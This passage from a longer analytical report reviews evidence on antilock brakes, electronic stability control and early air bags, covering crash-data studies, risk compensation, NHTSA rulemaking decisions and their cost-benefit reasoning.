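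Measured the same way, fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 percent with ABS, and fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 27 percent. These reductions roughly offset the extra run-off-road deaths. An earlier study of insurance claims had found almost no effect, probably because it combined all crashes, including many at speeds too low for ABS to matter.

### The long-term results

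Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis for NHTSA with crashes from 1995 to 2007, many times more data than before. They also corrected for the effect of air bags, which many models had gained at about the same time as ABS. Earlier researchers had credited the brakes with some lives that the air bags saved.

| Type of crash | Change with ABS | 90 percent bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes, cars | −1% | −4% to +2% |
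| All fatal crashes, light trucks | +1% | −4% to +6% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes, cars | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% | +20% to +50% |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, cars | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| Fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads, driver at fault, cars | −12% | −20% to −3% |
| All crashes, cars | −6% | −8% to −4% |
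| All crashes, light trucks | −8% | −11% to −3% |

The near-zero effect on deaths therefore combines gains and losses that fell on different people. With seat belts, any offsetting harm falls on pedestrians and cyclists. With ABS, pedestrians seem to have benefited, while more people died in cars that left the road. The Insurance Institute had also found that cars with ABS were more often in crashes that killed their own occupants and less often in crashes that killed someone outside the car.

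The gain for pedestrians is the least certain figure in the table. On wet, snowy and icy roads, where ABS is most likely to activate, Kahane and Dang found no reduction for cars. When they included non-fatal crashes, most of which involved animals, collisions of this kind rose by 8 percent for cars and 42 percent for light trucks. The drop in at-fault collisions with other vehicles is far more consistent. It was 37 percent for cars and 36 percent for light trucks across crashes of every severity on slippery roads, about what one would expect from the track tests.

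### Did drivers misuse the pedal?

For decades, driving instructors had taught people to pump the brakes on a slippery road. Pumping defeats ABS, which needs steady pressure. The pedal also shakes and makes a noise when ABS is working, and drivers who mistake this for a fault may lift their foot.

Many drivers certainly knew little about ABS. In a national telephone survey that NHTSA commissioned, 18 percent of respondents did not know whether their car had ABS, and 65 percent of those who drove a car with it had received no instruction in its benefits before driving it (summarised in Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*). Surveys elsewhere suggest that drivers outside the United States also lacked this knowledge. *Antilock braking system effectiveness in prevention of road traffic crashes in Iran* compares 1,232 drivers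 with ABS and 3,123 without. Those with ABS reported fewer crashes from brake failure but had about the same overall crash rate, and many did not know how to use the system.

Starting in 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign to teach drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The excess of fatal run-off-road crashes then dropped from 28 percent to 9 percent. In the later data, newer cars had about the same excess as older ones, so better hardware probably does not explain the drop, but learning might. The economists Harless and Hoffer found further support for this. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers in cars with ABS had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11 percent fewer. From 1996 to 1998, even the drinking drivers had no excess. They suggested that drinking drivers had been especially slow to learn how the brakes worked.

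But it is hard to see why misuse would still produce a 34 percent excess on slippery roads, where the same brakes, used by the same public, were preventing more than a third of at-fault collisions with other vehicles. Kahane and Dang think some people may still not have known how to use ABS, or may have had little practice, since it rarely activates during a car's life. That could account for part of the remaining excess.

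### Did drivers steer themselves off the road?

A driver who panics may brake hard and wrench the wheel at the same moment. Without ABS, the front wheels lock and steering has no effect, so the car often hits the obstacle ahead but stays on the road. ABS keeps the steering working, so the car may instead leave the road out of control. On this account, the brakes work as designed, and the harm comes from giving an untrained driver control of the steering in an emergency.

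NHTSA tested the idea by asking people to drive on a track, telling them it was studying normal driving. After 15 minutes, the experimenters pushed a Styrofoam car into their path. Drivers did tend to brake and steer together, and some steered too much, but few left the road as a result. A driving simulator gave similar results on steering. On the track, ABS significantly reduced the number of drivers who crashed on wet pavement. On dry pavement, 69 percent of drivers did not press the brake pedal hard enough to trigger ABS or lock the wheels.

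These experiments count against wild steering as the main cause, but milder steering may still have contributed. A tyre has only so much grip, and hard braking on a wet road uses up most of it. Kahane and Dang suggest that even moderate steering could then make the car slide sideways, which ABS cannot correct. The crash records fit this explanation quite well. On slippery roads, fatal crashes in which the side of a car hit a fixed object, usually after the car had begun to slide sideways, were 85 percent more common with ABS. But nobody has confirmed the mechanism in actual crashes, and it does not explain why the early excess was about as large on dry roads as on wet ones.

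Another possibility was that ABS had not caused that early pattern. Some models gained more powerful engines or a sportier image along with the new brakes, and might have attracted riskier buyers. Models that had ABS as standard and later dropped it provide a check, because the newer cars are the ones without ABS. Kahane and Dang found more run-off-road crashes with ABS on slippery roads in that group too, so changes in design or image are unlikely to fully explain the pattern.

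### Did drivers become bolder?

The classic evidence that drivers compensated for antilock brakes (ABS) comes from an experiment with Munich taxis. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without ABS, so bolder drivers could not choose the better brakes. The researchers were testing the prediction from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis that careless driving would eventually cancel the benefit of ABS. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in some conditions.

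Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that taxis with and without antilock brakes (ABS) had different kinds of crashes but did not differ in overall crash rate. A German forecast had predicted that ABS would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. More reckless driving would have cancelled a reduction of that size if it had raised the risk of a severe crash by only 11 to 18 percent.

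The experiment is weaker evidence for complete compensation than it first appears. The researchers did not study behaviour in the years from which the crash records came. They would have needed about 2,100 crashes in each group to distinguish a 6 percent fall from chance, and that many is hard to get in a taxi experiment. Taxi drivers also gain more than most people by arriving sooner, and they brake all day, so under Hedlund's conditions they are among the drivers most likely to compensate.

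Whether drivers go faster with ABS may depend as much on their knowledge of it as on their motives. In a Canadian closed-course experiment described by Mazzae and colleagues, Smiley and Rochford explained the benefits of ABS to 40 drivers and let half of them practise emergency stops with it. Those who had practised drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, on both wet and dry roads. Those who had heard only the explanation did not drive significantly faster. Training meant to solve the pedal problem may therefore also teach drivers that they can take more risks.

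Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tested whether ordinary car owners compensate for safer cars by driving less carefully. They argued that earlier studies of whole states or countries could not show who had bought the safer cars. If careful drivers buy ABS first, the brakes will look more effective than they are. So they followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 270 switched to a car with ABS. They modelled the choice of car and the risk of an accident together. To separate the two, they used factors that should affect the choice but not the risk, such as whether an insurer offered a discount for ABS.

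Careful drivers were more likely to have ABS, and it had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, but they never measured how anyone drove. They inferred the change in driving from the lack of a significant effect, assuming that ABS would otherwise have reduced collisions or injuries.

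Their estimates are also very imprecise. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. For collisions, the baseline driver in their model has roughly a 2.2 percent chance of having one in a given year without ABS. At the usual 95 percent margin of error, ABS might cut this to 0.7 percent or raise it to 8 percent. The 6 percent reduction that Kahane and Dang later found would bring it to about 2.1 percent, a change far too small for this study to detect. The result is compatible with complete compensation, with none, and with brakes that made driving more dangerous. Two of the three researchers, Maheshri and Winston, have since criticised the whole field's methods. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, they argue that researchers must choose between identifying what causes accidents and asking limited questions about policy.

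NHTSA measured directly how people drive with and without ABS. Mazzae and colleagues placed a laser speed gun and a video camera on bridges over four Ohio highways, recorded 7,464 vehicles, and used the licence plates to find out which had ABS. Drivers with ABS averaged 69.9 miles an hour and the others 69.5. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the site, the road surface and the age of the car. In Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, each participant drove instrumented cars for one month with ABS and one month without. The researchers found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. They did find the expected differences between age groups, which suggests that the instruments could detect a large enough change in driving style.

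Based on this programme, Kahane and Dang report "little or no evidence" that ABS made drivers more aggressive. That is fair for average drivers in ordinary conditions, but the speed guns covered only divided highways in daylight, and only one of the four sites had a curve. A month may also be too short for a driver to discover what the brakes can do. Mazzae and colleagues acknowledge that their licence-plate study could not address habitual risk-takers or drinking drivers, the group in which Harless and Hoffer found the early excess.

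The pattern of crashes is a better reason to doubt that bolder driving cancelled the benefit. Drivers who go faster and follow more closely should hit more cars and pedestrians as well as run off the road more often. Instead, collisions with other vehicles fell, and on dry roads, where most driving happens, the long-term rise in fatal run-off-road crashes was only 4 percent and not statistically significant. Some drivers probably did take more risks, especially those who had a reason to hurry and knew from practice what the brakes could do, but it is unlikely that most did, or that they did so enough to explain the deaths. After fifteen years of research, Kahane and Dang still had no convincing explanation for the extra run-off-road crashes, and the cause remains unknown.

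### The mandate that NHTSA put off

In December 1991, when the track tests were the main evidence available, Congress instructed NHTSA to begin considering new brake standards for cars and light trucks, including an ABS requirement, by the end of 1993. The agency published a first notice on 4 January 1994. It admitted it lacked the data to estimate what a mandate would achieve and asked for evidence. Kahane's evaluation appeared that December. On 12 July 1996, NHTSA indefinitely deferred any ABS requirement for light vehicles, citing the crash studies and the responses to its notice.

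Given what the agency knew in 1996, it was right to defer a mandate. The best estimate of lives saved was zero, one kind of fatal crash had risen by more than a quarter, and nobody could say why. A mandate would have forced the brakes on buyers who did not want them, only to shift deaths from one group to another. Buyers who wanted ABS could still get it. At least 55 percent of new cars have had it in every model year since 1994, so a mandate could have changed at most 45 percent of them. Even if crashes among those cars had fallen by the full 6 percent, crashes among all new cars would have fallen by less than 3 percent.

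The later reductions in non-fatal crashes strengthen the case for a mandate, but they don't show that deferring it was clearly a mistake. Kahane and Dang roughly estimated what ABS was worth if it saved no lives and prevented no serious injuries. Crashes that caused only property damage, minor injuries, and uninjured people in other crashes cost about $133 billion a year in 2006 dollars. Reducing that by 7 percent would save $9.3 billion, or between $6.0 and $7.6 billion after discounting, because the savings arrive over the life of the car. Fitting ABS to 17 million new vehicles a year at about $382 each cost $6.5 billion, so the benefits and costs were roughly equal, before counting repairs and extra fuel. Early systems cost nearly $600 each, which would have raised the annual total above $10 billion. The benefits would be larger if ABS also prevented some serious injuries, but Kahane and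 Dang had no firm basis for assuming that it did.

NHTSA handled the question less well after 1996. It deferred the requirement without setting a date to reconsider it. Between 2000 and 2002, three studies found that the rise in run-off-road crashes was no longer statistically significant, and the safety community concluded that the problem had mostly gone away. Kahane and Dang point out that those studies covered only two or three years of crashes, so they could easily have missed a smaller rise. NHTSA's own follow-up in 2000 also found significant reductions in several kinds of non-fatal crash, but it did not combine them into an overall effect. Kahane and Dang did so in 2009, when ABS was about to reach every new car anyway as part of the electronic stability control that the government had decided to require.

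## Electronic stability control, required on the strength of crash data

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the hardware of antilock brakes (ABS) to turn a car that has begun to slide. In 2007 NHTSA decided to require it on new cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs). By then researchers in four countries had compared crashes with and without ESC, and all had found large reductions. The agency had never had results like these for ABS.

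### How ESC corrects a skid

A car rotates as it follows a bend, and its yaw rate is the speed of that rotation. A car that drives half a circle in 10 seconds turns 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees a second. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) explains how ESC uses this figure. A computer calculates what the yaw rate should be from the car's speed, steering angle and sideways acceleration, and compares it with the rate a sensor measures. If the two diverge, the driver is losing control, often before he or she can feel it.

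If the back of the car slides outwards in a left-hand bend, the car is rotating too fast, so ESC briefly brakes the right front wheel to pull the nose back to the right. If the front slides instead, the car is rotating too slowly, and ESC brakes the left rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. Most systems also cut engine power. The driver only has to steer in the intended direction, and often doesn't notice that the system has acted.

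ESC cannot add grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. ESC also does not help a driver who falls asleep. In these known failure cases, the system fails to prevent a crash but does not cause one.

In a driving simulator at the University of Iowa, 120 people faced a car pulling out from the right, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 180 trials without ESC and in 6 of 180 with it. But ABS had also done very well in controlled tests, so NHTSA needed evidence from real roads.

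### The crash studies

In 2004 the agency used the same ratio method as in its ABS studies to compare models that had gained ESC as standard equipment with earlier versions of the same models. Fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, were 30 percent less common in cars with ESC and 63 percent less common in SUVs with it. But the sample was narrow, with few SUVs and mainly Mercedes-Benz, BMW and General Motors luxury models among the cars.

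A follow-up study added newer data and used a stricter control group, made up of collisions on dry roads in which the driver was not at fault. NHTSA relied on its results for the rule:

| Type of crash | Reduction with ESC, cars (90 percent bounds) | Reduction with ESC, light trucks (90 percent bounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | 35% (20 to 51) | 67% (55 to 78) |
| Fatal single-vehicle rollovers | 69% (52 to 87) | 88% (81 to 95) |
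| Fatal collisions between vehicles, driver at fault | 19% (−2 to 39) | 38% (16 to 60) |
| All fatal crashes | 14% (3 to 25) | 29% (21 to 38) |
| All crashes | 8% (5 to 11) | 13% (9 to 16) |

Other groups also found large effects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that ESC prevented 56 percent of fatal single-vehicle crashes, and a Japanese study put the figure at 50 percent. University of Michigan researchers found that the odds of a fatal single-vehicle crash fell by 30 percent for cars and 50 percent for SUVs. A Swedish team found 21.6 percent fewer serious and fatal crashes of nearly all kinds. A German study estimated that ESC would prevent 35 percent of all vehicle deaths.

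The pattern of the reduction in crashes was as persuasive as its size. A device that stops cars from spinning off the road should reduce rollovers most, since they usually begin that way, and have little effect on collisions caused by other drivers. The crash records closely matched these expectations, which had not been the case for ABS.

Rollovers killed more than 10,000 of the 33,000 vehicle occupants who died in 2004. NHTSA had also tried a milder measure before the mandate. According to the text of the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the agency began publishing rollover ratings in 2001, and manufacturers responded by making many SUVs wider and more stable. But buyers kept asking for more ground clearance and carrying capacity, which limited what the ratings could achieve. In 2005 Congress ordered a rule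 on rollover prevention by April 2009, and NHTSA issued it two years early.

Carmakers' trade associations warned that the estimated benefits could be "overly optimistic" because the data were limited. The criticism was fair for the light-truck figures, which came mostly from SUVs and might not apply to pickups and minivans. NHTSA responded by calculating the benefits twice, once with the measured effect for light trucks and once with the much lower effect for cars.

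### ABS and ESC combined

ESC needs ABS, so mandating ESC also put ABS on cars whose buyers might not have chosen it. In long-term crash data, ABS was associated with 9 percent more fatal run-off-road crashes in cars. The question was whether ESC prevented enough of these crashes to outweigh the increase.

Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, cites the agency's 2007 estimate that ESC cut fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 36 percent, which leaves 64 percent of them. The cars in that comparison generally had ABS both before and after they gained ESC, so the 36 percent comes on top of whatever ABS does, and the two effects multiply:

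combined effect = 1 − (1.09 × 0.64) = 0.30

A car with both systems therefore has about 30 percent fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than a car with neither. If ABS raised these crashes by 3 percent or 15 percent, the ends of its 90 percent bounds, the reduction would be 34 percent or 26 percent. ABS would have to raise them by 56 percent to cancel the gain from ESC. NHTSA could therefore require ABS as part of ESC without finding out why ABS had sent more cars off the road.

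### What the rule added to voluntary adoption

NHTSA estimated that ESC would save between 5,319 and 9,611 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule, because carmakers were already installing ESC. They had fitted it to 10 percent of new vehicles in the 2003 model year and 29 percent in 2006, and their confidential production plans implied 71 percent by 2011. NHTSA used that 71 percent as its baseline and counted only the lives saved by adding ESC to the remaining 29 percent.

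The lower estimate is that the rule saves 1,547 lives a year. In the crash data, 7,717 people a year died in single-vehicle crashes of cars that ESC might have affected. Without the rule, 35 percent of new cars would have lacked ESC, and ESC prevents 35 percent of such deaths, so the rule saves 7,717 × 0.35 × 0.35, or 945 lives. For light trucks, 7,480 people a year died, and 23 percent of new vehicles would have lacked ESC. Assuming ESC prevents the same share of deaths as in cars, the rule saves 7,480 × 0.23 × 0.35, or 602 lives. The higher estimate uses the effect measured for light trucks, 67 percent, and adds 437 lives saved in collisions between vehicles.

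The baseline could be wrong in either direction. NHTSA acknowledged that the plans might already reflect the order from Congress. If so, some of the "voluntary" systems were an early effect of the law, and the estimate understates the rule's benefit. The agency also assumed that adoption would stop at 71 percent, although it had been rising quickly and Ford had announced in September 2006 that all its light vehicles would have ESC by 2010. If adoption would have kept rising without the rule, the estimate overstates the benefit. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the baseline. Its first and last rows are rough calculations that assume the same share for cars and light trucks.

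| New vehicles that would have ESC without the rule | Lives the rule saves each year |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 2,700 to 4,800 |
| 71% (NHTSA's baseline) | 1,547 to 2,534 |
| 90% | about 530 to 960 |

Later production figures help a little in judging the baseline. They appear in NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), and can be set beside the plans that carmakers had in the summer of 2006:

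| Model year | Cars with ESC, planned | Cars with ESC, actual | Light trucks with ESC, planned | Light trucks with ESC, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 36% | 25% | 64% | 69% |
| 2009 (rule begins) | 44% | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| 2010 | 52% | 76% | 74% | 87% |
| 2011 | 65% | 92% | 77% | 94% |

Manufacturers fitted electronic stability control to fewer cars than they had planned until the rule took effect, and then to far more than planned. This suggests that the mandate mattered more for cars than NHTSA had assumed, although buyer demand may also have grown in those years.

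### Costs and benefits of the rule

ESC cost $111 per vehicle and ABS cost $368, or $479 for both. Each year, about 1.2 million new vehicles needed both systems and 3.7 million needed only ESC, for a total cost of $985 million. The average across all 17 million new vehicles was $58. Roughly 45 percent of the money went to ABS, which had not saved a measurable number of lives on its own.

Fewer crashes meant less property damage and fewer traffic jams, which offset $247 million to $436 million of this cost a year, depending on the estimate of benefits and on how heavily the agency discounted future savings. Extra fuel to carry the equipment cost $22 million to $27 million. The net cost was therefore $576 million to $760 million.

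To compare this with the benefits, NHTSA converted injuries into fractions of a death, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.71 for a critical one. The net cost per equivalent life saved was between about $180,000 and $450,000, and the agency then valued preventing a death at $3.75 million. Net benefits were between $5.6 billion and $11.4 billion a year. Even on the least favourable assumptions, the benefits could have been 85 percent smaller and still have covered the costs.

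An error in the baseline affects the mandate's value for money less than it affects the number of lives saved. If more carmakers would have fitted ESC anyway, the rule saves fewer people, but it also makes fewer companies buy equipment. A mandate's value for money therefore stays fairly close to that of the technology, while the number of lives it saves can be far smaller. Quoting the 9,611 lives as a reason for the law overstates its effect about fourfold.

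The agency had more trouble explaining why the market would not bring ESC to all new vehicles without a mandate. It suggested that buyers might ignore benefits to other people, such as drivers whom a skidding car would otherwise hit. This argument is weak on the agency's own figures, since at most 437 of the 2,534 lives saved would be in collisions between vehicles. Nearly all the rest would be people travelling in the vehicle with ESC. Better reasons are that buyers find it hard to judge a device they may need once in ten years, and that passengers do not choose the car.

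### How the rule dealt with imperfection

NHTSA required both the equipment itself and a minimum level of performance. In the performance test, the vehicle coasts at 50 miles an hour while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way, then the other, pauses and straightens it. One second after the wheel is straightened, the car's yaw rate must be at most 35 percent of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds at most 20 percent. A car that barely responded to the steering could meet those limits without being any safer, so lighter vehicles must also move at least six feet sideways within 1.07 seconds of the first turn of the wheel.

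This test covers only skids in which the back of the car slides out. Engineers had no repeatable test for skids in which the front slides, and expected to need several more years to develop one. NHTSA also thought it nearly impossible to design a single test that manufacturers could pass only by fitting ESC, so it wrote a definition of the equipment into the rule. The system must be able to brake all four wheels individually, measure the yaw rate, monitor the steering and correct both kinds of skid. Manufacturers must also hand over technical documents on request. The agency considered waiting for a better test, but decided that too many people would die during the delay.

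The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration excluded older systems that braked only the front wheels. They prevented about 33 percent of run-off-road crashes in cars, compared with 48 percent for four-wheel systems, and cost only about $10 less. The agency also declined to require roll stability control, a newer feature that brakes hard when a tall vehicle is about to tip over, because too few vehicles had it for crash data to show whether it worked.

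A broken ESC system gives no protection, and a driver might not notice the fault. The rule therefore requires a warning light that stays on as long as the fault lasts. It does not require a signal when the system is correcting a skid. In a second simulator experiment, participants who heard a sound at that moment left the road in 15 percent of trials, while those who received no signal did so in 7 percent. The sound seems to have distracted or startled drivers, especially older ones, when they most needed to steer.

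Drivers sometimes have good reason to turn ESC off, for example when the car is stuck in sand or has snow chains on. The rule lets manufacturers provide an off switch, but ESC must normally come back on the next time the driver starts the car. A driver who dislikes the system can still avoid it, but has to press the button on every trip. The switch lets drivers deal with a known failure case, and the automatic reset prevents a single decision from disabling ESC permanently.

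NHTSA phased the requirement in. Each large manufacturer had to fit ESC to 55 percent of its vehicles in the 2009 model year, 75 percent in 2010, 95 percent in 2011 and all of them from 2012. The agency had originally proposed 30, 60 and 90 percent for the first three years. It also let companies wait until the end of the phase-in to standardise the warning lights and switches, so that disputes over symbols would not delay ESC itself.

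Companies that ran ahead of the schedule could use the surplus as credit in later years. NHTSA estimated that the same schedule without credits would have saved another 1,000 to 1,600 lives over the lifetime of those three model years, for about $700 million more in equipment. That looks like good value if a life is valued at $3.75 million. The agency kept the credits because some manufacturers would otherwise have had to redesign models that had no provision for ESC, in some cases just before dropping them. It never estimated what the redesigns would have cost, so it is hard to say whether the decision was right.

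### Results since the mandate

By 2014, ESC had spread to ordinary cars and pickups, so Kahane could correct for the luxury bias of the early samples. He compared up to three model years on either side of ESC's introduction for 59 cars and 54 light trucks. When estimating the effect on rollovers, he left out models that had gained rollover air bags at the same time. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by 37.8 percent in cars and 55.9 percent in light trucks. The figure for cars was slightly better than in 2007, but the figure for light trucks was clearly lower than the original 67 percent, so the carmakers had been partly right. There was now also enough data to show a 16 percent reduction in fatal collisions between vehicles in which the driver of the ESC-equipped vehicle was at fault. This included collisions caused by car drivers, for which NHTSA had counted no reduction. Putting these figures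 into the agency's 2007 calculation gives about 2,600 lives saved a year by the rule, just above the top of the original range.

NHTSA also estimates how many lives ESC has saved. If F people die in vehicles with ESC, and ESC prevents a share E of the deaths that would otherwise occur, then it has saved F × E / (1 − E) lives. In 2015, 1,411 people died in relevant crashes of cars with ESC as standard, which implies that ESC saved 1,411 × 0.378 / 0.622, or 857, lives in those cars. The estimate for light trucks was another 1,091. NHTSA put the total for 2011 to 2015 at 7,024, a cautious figure because it omits models on which ESC was optional and collisions between vehicles.

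The estimate counts lives saved by ESC in all vehicles, including the many that would have had it without the law. The rule's own effect also grows slowly, because people keep their cars for years. In 2014, fewer than half of the registered vehicles in the United States had ESC.

The most recent evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, most of them not fatal. It looked at rollovers in which the vehicle hit nothing before tipping over, except something like a kerb or ditch that tripped it. After adjustment for travel speed and vehicle type, ESC reduced the relative risk of such a rollover by 47.7 percent (95 percent interval, 16.1 to 67.3 percent).

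The same evaluation mistakenly states that a vehicle with ESC is "51.6 percent less likely" to have such a crash. The odds ratio was about 0.516, so the odds with ESC were about 48 percent lower than without it. This is almost the same as the fall in relative risk, as expected for a rare event.

The estimate also excludes about half the vehicles because police had not recorded their travel speed. Adjusting for speed hides one form of risk compensation, too. If drivers went faster because they had ESC, the adjustment would remove the extra rollovers that resulted. Webb notes that the study evaluates ESC systems in general, not the effect of the federal rule.

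### Whether drivers took more risks

Surveys suggest that some drivers would take more risks if their cars had ESC. *Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Vadeby, 2009) describes a survey that a Swedish team sent in 2008 to 2,000 drivers, half of whom had cars with ESC. The team asked drivers to imagine a badly rutted country road in pouring rain, with large puddles, and to say how likely they were to drive at the limit of 90 kilometres an hour. The 959 who replied said they were more likely to do so when they imagined having ESC than when they imagined driving without it.

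The journal article on the survey, *Car drivers’ perceptions of electronic stability control (ESC) systems*, puts this more strongly, stating that drivers report driving "even more carelessly" when they believe they have ESC. But the participants were describing how they would drive an imagined car. Asking the same person about both versions also encourages different answers, and Vadeby points out that some participants may have been saying what they thought the system was for.

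In a telephone survey of Canadians who owned cars with ESC, 23 percent of those who knew they had the system had noticed lasting changes in how they drove. But more than a third of the owners did not know they had it, so under Hedlund's conditions they were unlikely to compensate.

The crash studies are better evidence than either survey. They compare vehicles that people were driving in traffic, so their results already include any bolder driving by owners who had ESC, apart from the speed that Webb's adjustment removes. The 14 percent fall in fatal crashes for cars and the 29 percent fall for light trucks already reflect how drivers reacted. Pedestrian deaths are another check, as they were for seat belts. Kahane found 4.7 percent more fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers may therefore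 have compensated somewhat, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit.

In the Swedish survey, more than 35 percent of drivers whose cars lacked ESC wrongly said that they had it. If that belief led them to take more risks on wet roads, they did so without ESC's protection, a danger that comparisons of cars with and without ESC could miss. A mandate gradually removes this danger, because anyone who assumes that an American car from the 2012 model year or later has ESC is almost certainly right.

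## Air bags, which saved thousands of people and killed some children

Early air bags themselves killed some people, mostly children, in crashes they would otherwise have survived. By contrast, when electronic stability control fails, the driver has a crash that would have happened anyway. Air bags still saved far more people than they killed. Risk compensation is less of a concern than with brakes. Drivers cannot feel an air bag until they crash, so Hedlund's conditions predict little change in how they drive.

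### Why an air bag could kill

Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, describes the timing of a crash into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. The bumper stops at once, but for about 50 milliseconds the cabin keeps moving and the people inside stay in their seats. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds the cabin stops, and anyone without a belt flies into the steering wheel or dashboard at close to 30 miles an hour. The bag must be full before then. In less than 50 milliseconds, sensors detect the crash, a control unit fires the propellant, and gas drives the bag out through a cover in the wheel or dashboard. The person then sinks into the bag and pushes the gas out through vents, which slows the body gradually.

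To fill so quickly, the bag must start at a much higher pressure than it ends with. An adult sitting back in the seat meets a full, soft bag, but someone within two or three inches of the cover is hit by the bag as it bursts out. An infant in a rear-facing seat in the front is always close to the cover. Older children slide towards it when the driver brakes hard, because the braking can pull them forward with a force equal to their weight, and most small children cannot brace their feet against the floor. Short drivers often sit close to the wheel to reach the pedals.

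A government test helped determine how forceful the bags were. The federal standard required a car to protect unbelted dummies the size of an average man when it hit a barrier at 30 miles an hour. This made sense in the early 1980s, when fewer than 15 percent of people wore belts and the vast majority of those killed were unbelted. But to stop a heavy, unbelted body, a bag has to fill with a lot of gas very quickly, and bags in small cars had to fill even faster because small cars stop more abruptly. The test included no child dummies, so a bag could pass it and still be deadly to a child.

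In the 1970s, researchers saw the danger in laboratory simulations, and analysts weighed it against the expected benefits. They predicted that almost every group except infants would gain far more than it lost. NHTSA concluded in a 1980 progress report that air bags would, on balance, give small children substantial protection. The agency had identified the danger to infants in rear-facing seats but misjudged the danger to older children, who would make up most of the deaths.

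### The path to the mandate

General Motors offered air bags as an option from 1974 to 1976, fitted them to as many as 10,000 vehicles, and then stopped, citing a lack of customer interest. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant, starting with the 1982 model year. Companies could choose between air bags and belts that fastened automatically. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in nearly every car, mostly of a kind that owners could permanently detach. NHTSA decided it could no longer predict a significant benefit, and withdrew the rule.

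Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in State Farm that the withdrawal was unlawful. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags alone, since its doubts concerned only the belts. Five also found that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An automatic belt stays fastened until someone detaches it, so people who forget to buckle up might well keep wearing it. The agency had no direct evidence that they would not.

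The Court did not require certainty about a rule's benefits. An agency may decline to issue a rule because the benefits are doubtful, as NHTSA later did with antilock brakes, and it may withdraw an existing rule for the same reason. But to withdraw one, it must point to the evidence behind the doubt, consider the obvious alternatives and explain how the facts led to its choice. The decision therefore gives some protection to an imperfect safeguard that is already law, though it does not oblige an agency to adopt one.

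According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a rule the agency issued in 1984 required automatic protection in 10 percent of cars in the 1987 model year, rising to all cars in 1990, but let companies use automatic belts instead of air bags. Congress removed that choice in 1991 by requiring air bags for drivers and front passengers in all cars built after 1 September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. NHTSA confirmed the first death from an air bag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993, so Congress acted before anyone had confirmed that air bags were killing children on the road.

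Carmakers installed passenger air bags sooner than the law required. By the 1996 model year they had built about 27 million vehicles with them, although they could still have used automatic belts in cars instead. Some of the early deaths therefore belong in the baseline of what would have happened without a mandate, because companies might have installed the bags anyway. The test with unbelted dummies is harder to discount as a cause, because it shaped both the bags that companies chose to install and the ones they had to.

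### The count in November 1996

NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* estimates that air bags had saved 1,664 people by November 1996, of whom 1,500 were drivers and 164 were passengers. Investigators had also found 31 crashes in which a passenger bag killed a child. Bags had killed 19 drivers and one adult passenger, a 98-year-old woman. That is about 33 lives saved for each life lost across both seats, but only about five for the passenger seat alone. The number of children killed rose quickly as passenger bags became common, from one in 1993 to five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 17 in the first ten and a half months of 1996.

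These crashes were fairly minor. Nine of the children were infants in rear-facing seats. The case records in NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2007) show that in seven of those crashes, the infant was properly strapped into a properly secured seat. The adults' mistake was putting the seat in the front. Of the other 22 children, 18 were unrestrained.

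The agency also projected what would happen each year if every car and light truck had bags like these and nobody changed where children sat:

| People in the front seats | Projected effect each year |
|---|---|
| Drivers without belts | 1,686 saved |
| Drivers with belts | 616 saved |
| Passengers aged 13 and over without belts | 491 saved |
| Passengers aged 13 and over with belts | 223 saved |
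| Forward-facing children aged 12 and under | 90 killed |
| Infants in rear-facing seats | 38 killed |

On these figures, the air bags would save 3,016 people and kill 128 children. About 72 percent of those saved would be unbelted.

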